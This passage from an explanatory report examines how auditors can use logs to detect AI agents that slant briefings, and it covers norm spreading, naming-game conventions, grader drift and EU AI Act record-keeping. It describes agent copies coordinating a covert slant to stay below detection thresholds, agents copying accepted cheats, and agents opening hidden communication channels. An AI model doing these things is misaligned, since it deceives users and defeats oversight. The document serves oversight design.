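Shared records also make it hard to keep the rate of slanted output low. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an idea with a probability p of passing from one agent to another tends to keep spreading if each agent meets more than 1/p others. Suppose 20 later agents read each slanted briefing, and 4% of them write a slanted briefing as a result. Each slanted briefing leads to 0.8 more on average, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five for every original one. With 30 readers, each leads to 1.2 more, and the number of slanted briefings keeps growing until something stops it.

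In the first case, copying would raise the rate of slanted briefings from one in a thousand to about one in two hundred. This would increase the assistant's influence but also make it easier to detect. An auditor would need roughly a twenty-fifth as many briefings, although the slanted ones would come in clusters, which would partly offset that reduction.

### Conventions that form through contact

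Unlike isolated copies, agents that meet repeatedly can settle on conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five turns and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

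All four models tested reached a group-wide convention, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also did so.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents without a record had no detectable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with chance, but about 56% of the time by their third. This happened because agents responded unevenly to similar histories. With one mixed history, they chose M 85% of the time, but with its mirror image they chose Q only 45% of the time.

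An auditor who sampled a thousand first answers from this model would have found nothing wrong. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the result and finds that interaction between agents can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or override its preferences.

Larger groups may also be more predictable. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had GPT-4o agents agree on whether to call something "Dog" or "Cat". With 8 agents, the chosen name varied from run to run, but with 800, a weak preference for "Cat" consistently decided the outcome. If this holds outside the naming task, a slight bias that looks like chance in a small test could determine what a large group of connected agents does.

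Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter to groups that had settled on one letter as a convention. The share of these agents needed to make the group switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

The agents in these games agreed on arbitrary labels, and nobody measured an effect on people. Ashery's agents also learned after every turn whether they had matched, while agents that slanted briefings would get no such feedback on whether their rates agreed. The games therefore show how copies could come to slant briefings in the same direction, but they provide little evidence about whether copies could settle on a rate that keeps their total influence below the detection threshold.

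### How earlier verdicts tilt later ones

A record can also influence the agent that produced it. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready to use, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. The models judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 verdicts, 90% of them the same, in the same conversation.

Across 84,088 model calls, the earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The shift was larger on items where a model's answers already varied, and fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier verdicts, but the paper's formula, read literally, gives the opposite sign. The reported standardised effect is 0.17, but about 7% of the replies were unusable, and the effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on what those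 replies would have been.

The models were following what looked like their own earlier answers, so the experiment doesn't show how they respond to other agents' verdicts or whether users change their minds. The result matters more directly for auditors who use a model to grade logs, because its earlier verdicts may distort later ones if it grades many logs in one conversation. An error of five points would be a hundred times the 0.05 points that the assistant's lean adds to its share of favourable answers. Temkit's remedy is to start a new conversation for every item.

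### What observers gain from logs

Logs let auditors count things that never reach a user, such as a slanted paragraph that the agent wrote and a human editor removed. They can also provide stronger evidence of a lean than finished answers do. Suppose an unbiased agent opens a report and then leaves it out in 4% of briefings, and half of these reports are critical of nuclear power. If a lean makes the agent omit one more critical report per thousand briefings, an auditor who compares omissions of critical reports with omissions of other reports needs about 250,000 logs to detect it, instead of 6.2 million finished answers.

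An auditor can also restart an agent from a recorded point, much as with stored chats, and see how often it makes the same choice. Removing one file before the restart shows whether that file affected the choice. The log has to preserve the web pages and files as the agent saw them, because they may have changed since.

Stored logs also help auditors pool evidence over time. Under the square-root law, if the volume of work stayed the same, auditors with five years of logs could detect a lean about a third the size of the smallest they could detect with six months of logs. Developers replace models more often than every five years, but logs record the model version, so auditors can at least avoid mixing answers from different weights.

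### Where logs fall short

The reasoning in a log may omit the real cause of an action. For that reason, although some of Vaid's agents wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed this was acceptable, Vaid puts more weight on experiments that showed agents the same cheat under different labels. In one of these experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Auditors can use a model's stated reasons to choose what to vary in a replay.

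A log of the agent's work also doesn't show how that work affected the reader. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and systems divide, supervise and correct work, and that records of inputs and outputs don't capture this. If an agent slants a briefing by leaving out a report, the log can prove the omission, but someone would still have to ask the reader whether the briefing changed a decision.

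Sampling makes the volume of conversations less of a problem. A random 1% of the example's 5.2 billion yearly conversations is 52 million. If each contained one countable answer, the assistant's lean would be about seven standard errors above a known baseline. Sampling works less well for behaviour so rare that it occurs only a few times in the whole year.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because logs can contain a client's documents and personal details. Deleting logs early protects the client but also destroys evidence. If people begin to suspect an assistant eight months after a referendum, a company that deletes its logs after six months will no longer have the ones from before the vote.

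Companies may also fail to find the logs they have. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. A general chatbot usually falls outside this class, even if people ask it about politics.

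- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists what the records are for: identifying risks and substantial changes, and monitoring the system in use.
- Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out.
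- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* says they must monitor it and also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products regulated under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

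The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies under its supervision to keep any data the Office needs to check compliance with the Act. Such an order could preserve logs that would otherwise expire, but only for that purpose. The Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which events to record, so a log could comply without containing the agent's reasoning or the reports it left out. Articles 12 and 26 also don't limit other AI agents' access to the logs.

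### Who should be able to read them

A copy could learn little about the group's total influence from a few log entries. If the assistant slants one briefing in a thousand, a copy that reads 100 logs has a 90% chance of finding no slanted briefings. A copy that could search a million logs would find about 1,000 and could estimate the rate to within a few percent. It would then have much of the auditor's information, which stateless copies otherwise lack. Restricting the copies' access to logs keeps this information from them without limiting what the auditor can see.

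appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises companies to define who can access logs and under what conditions. For logs to help observers more than copies, those conditions should cover AI agents as well as staff:

- The software around the agent writes the log, and no agent can edit it or open the logs of other instances.
- Auditors keep their counts, sampling rules and alarm levels out of every file that the agents can read.
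- A model that grades logs reads each one in a new conversation and, ideally, comes from a different developer than the agent. It returns its verdicts only to the auditors.
- Someone outside the team that runs the agents can examine the logs before they expire.

Agents still need to share work under these rules. A team that writes software together has to read the same code, and blocking that would make the agents much less useful. Companies can instead limit what else the shared files reveal. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and delivering warnings before acceptance. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% for an unlabelled cheat.

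Companies also have to watch for channels they did not create. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes cases in which agents that were supposed to work independently found a shared space and used it to communicate. A log should therefore record every file and page an agent opens, even those the company did not intend for communication between agents.

With that information, auditors can measure how a shared record affects later agents by showing an earlier briefing to a random half of them and comparing the two halves. Detecting a rise in slanted briefings from 1% to 2% would take about 1,800 agents in each half.
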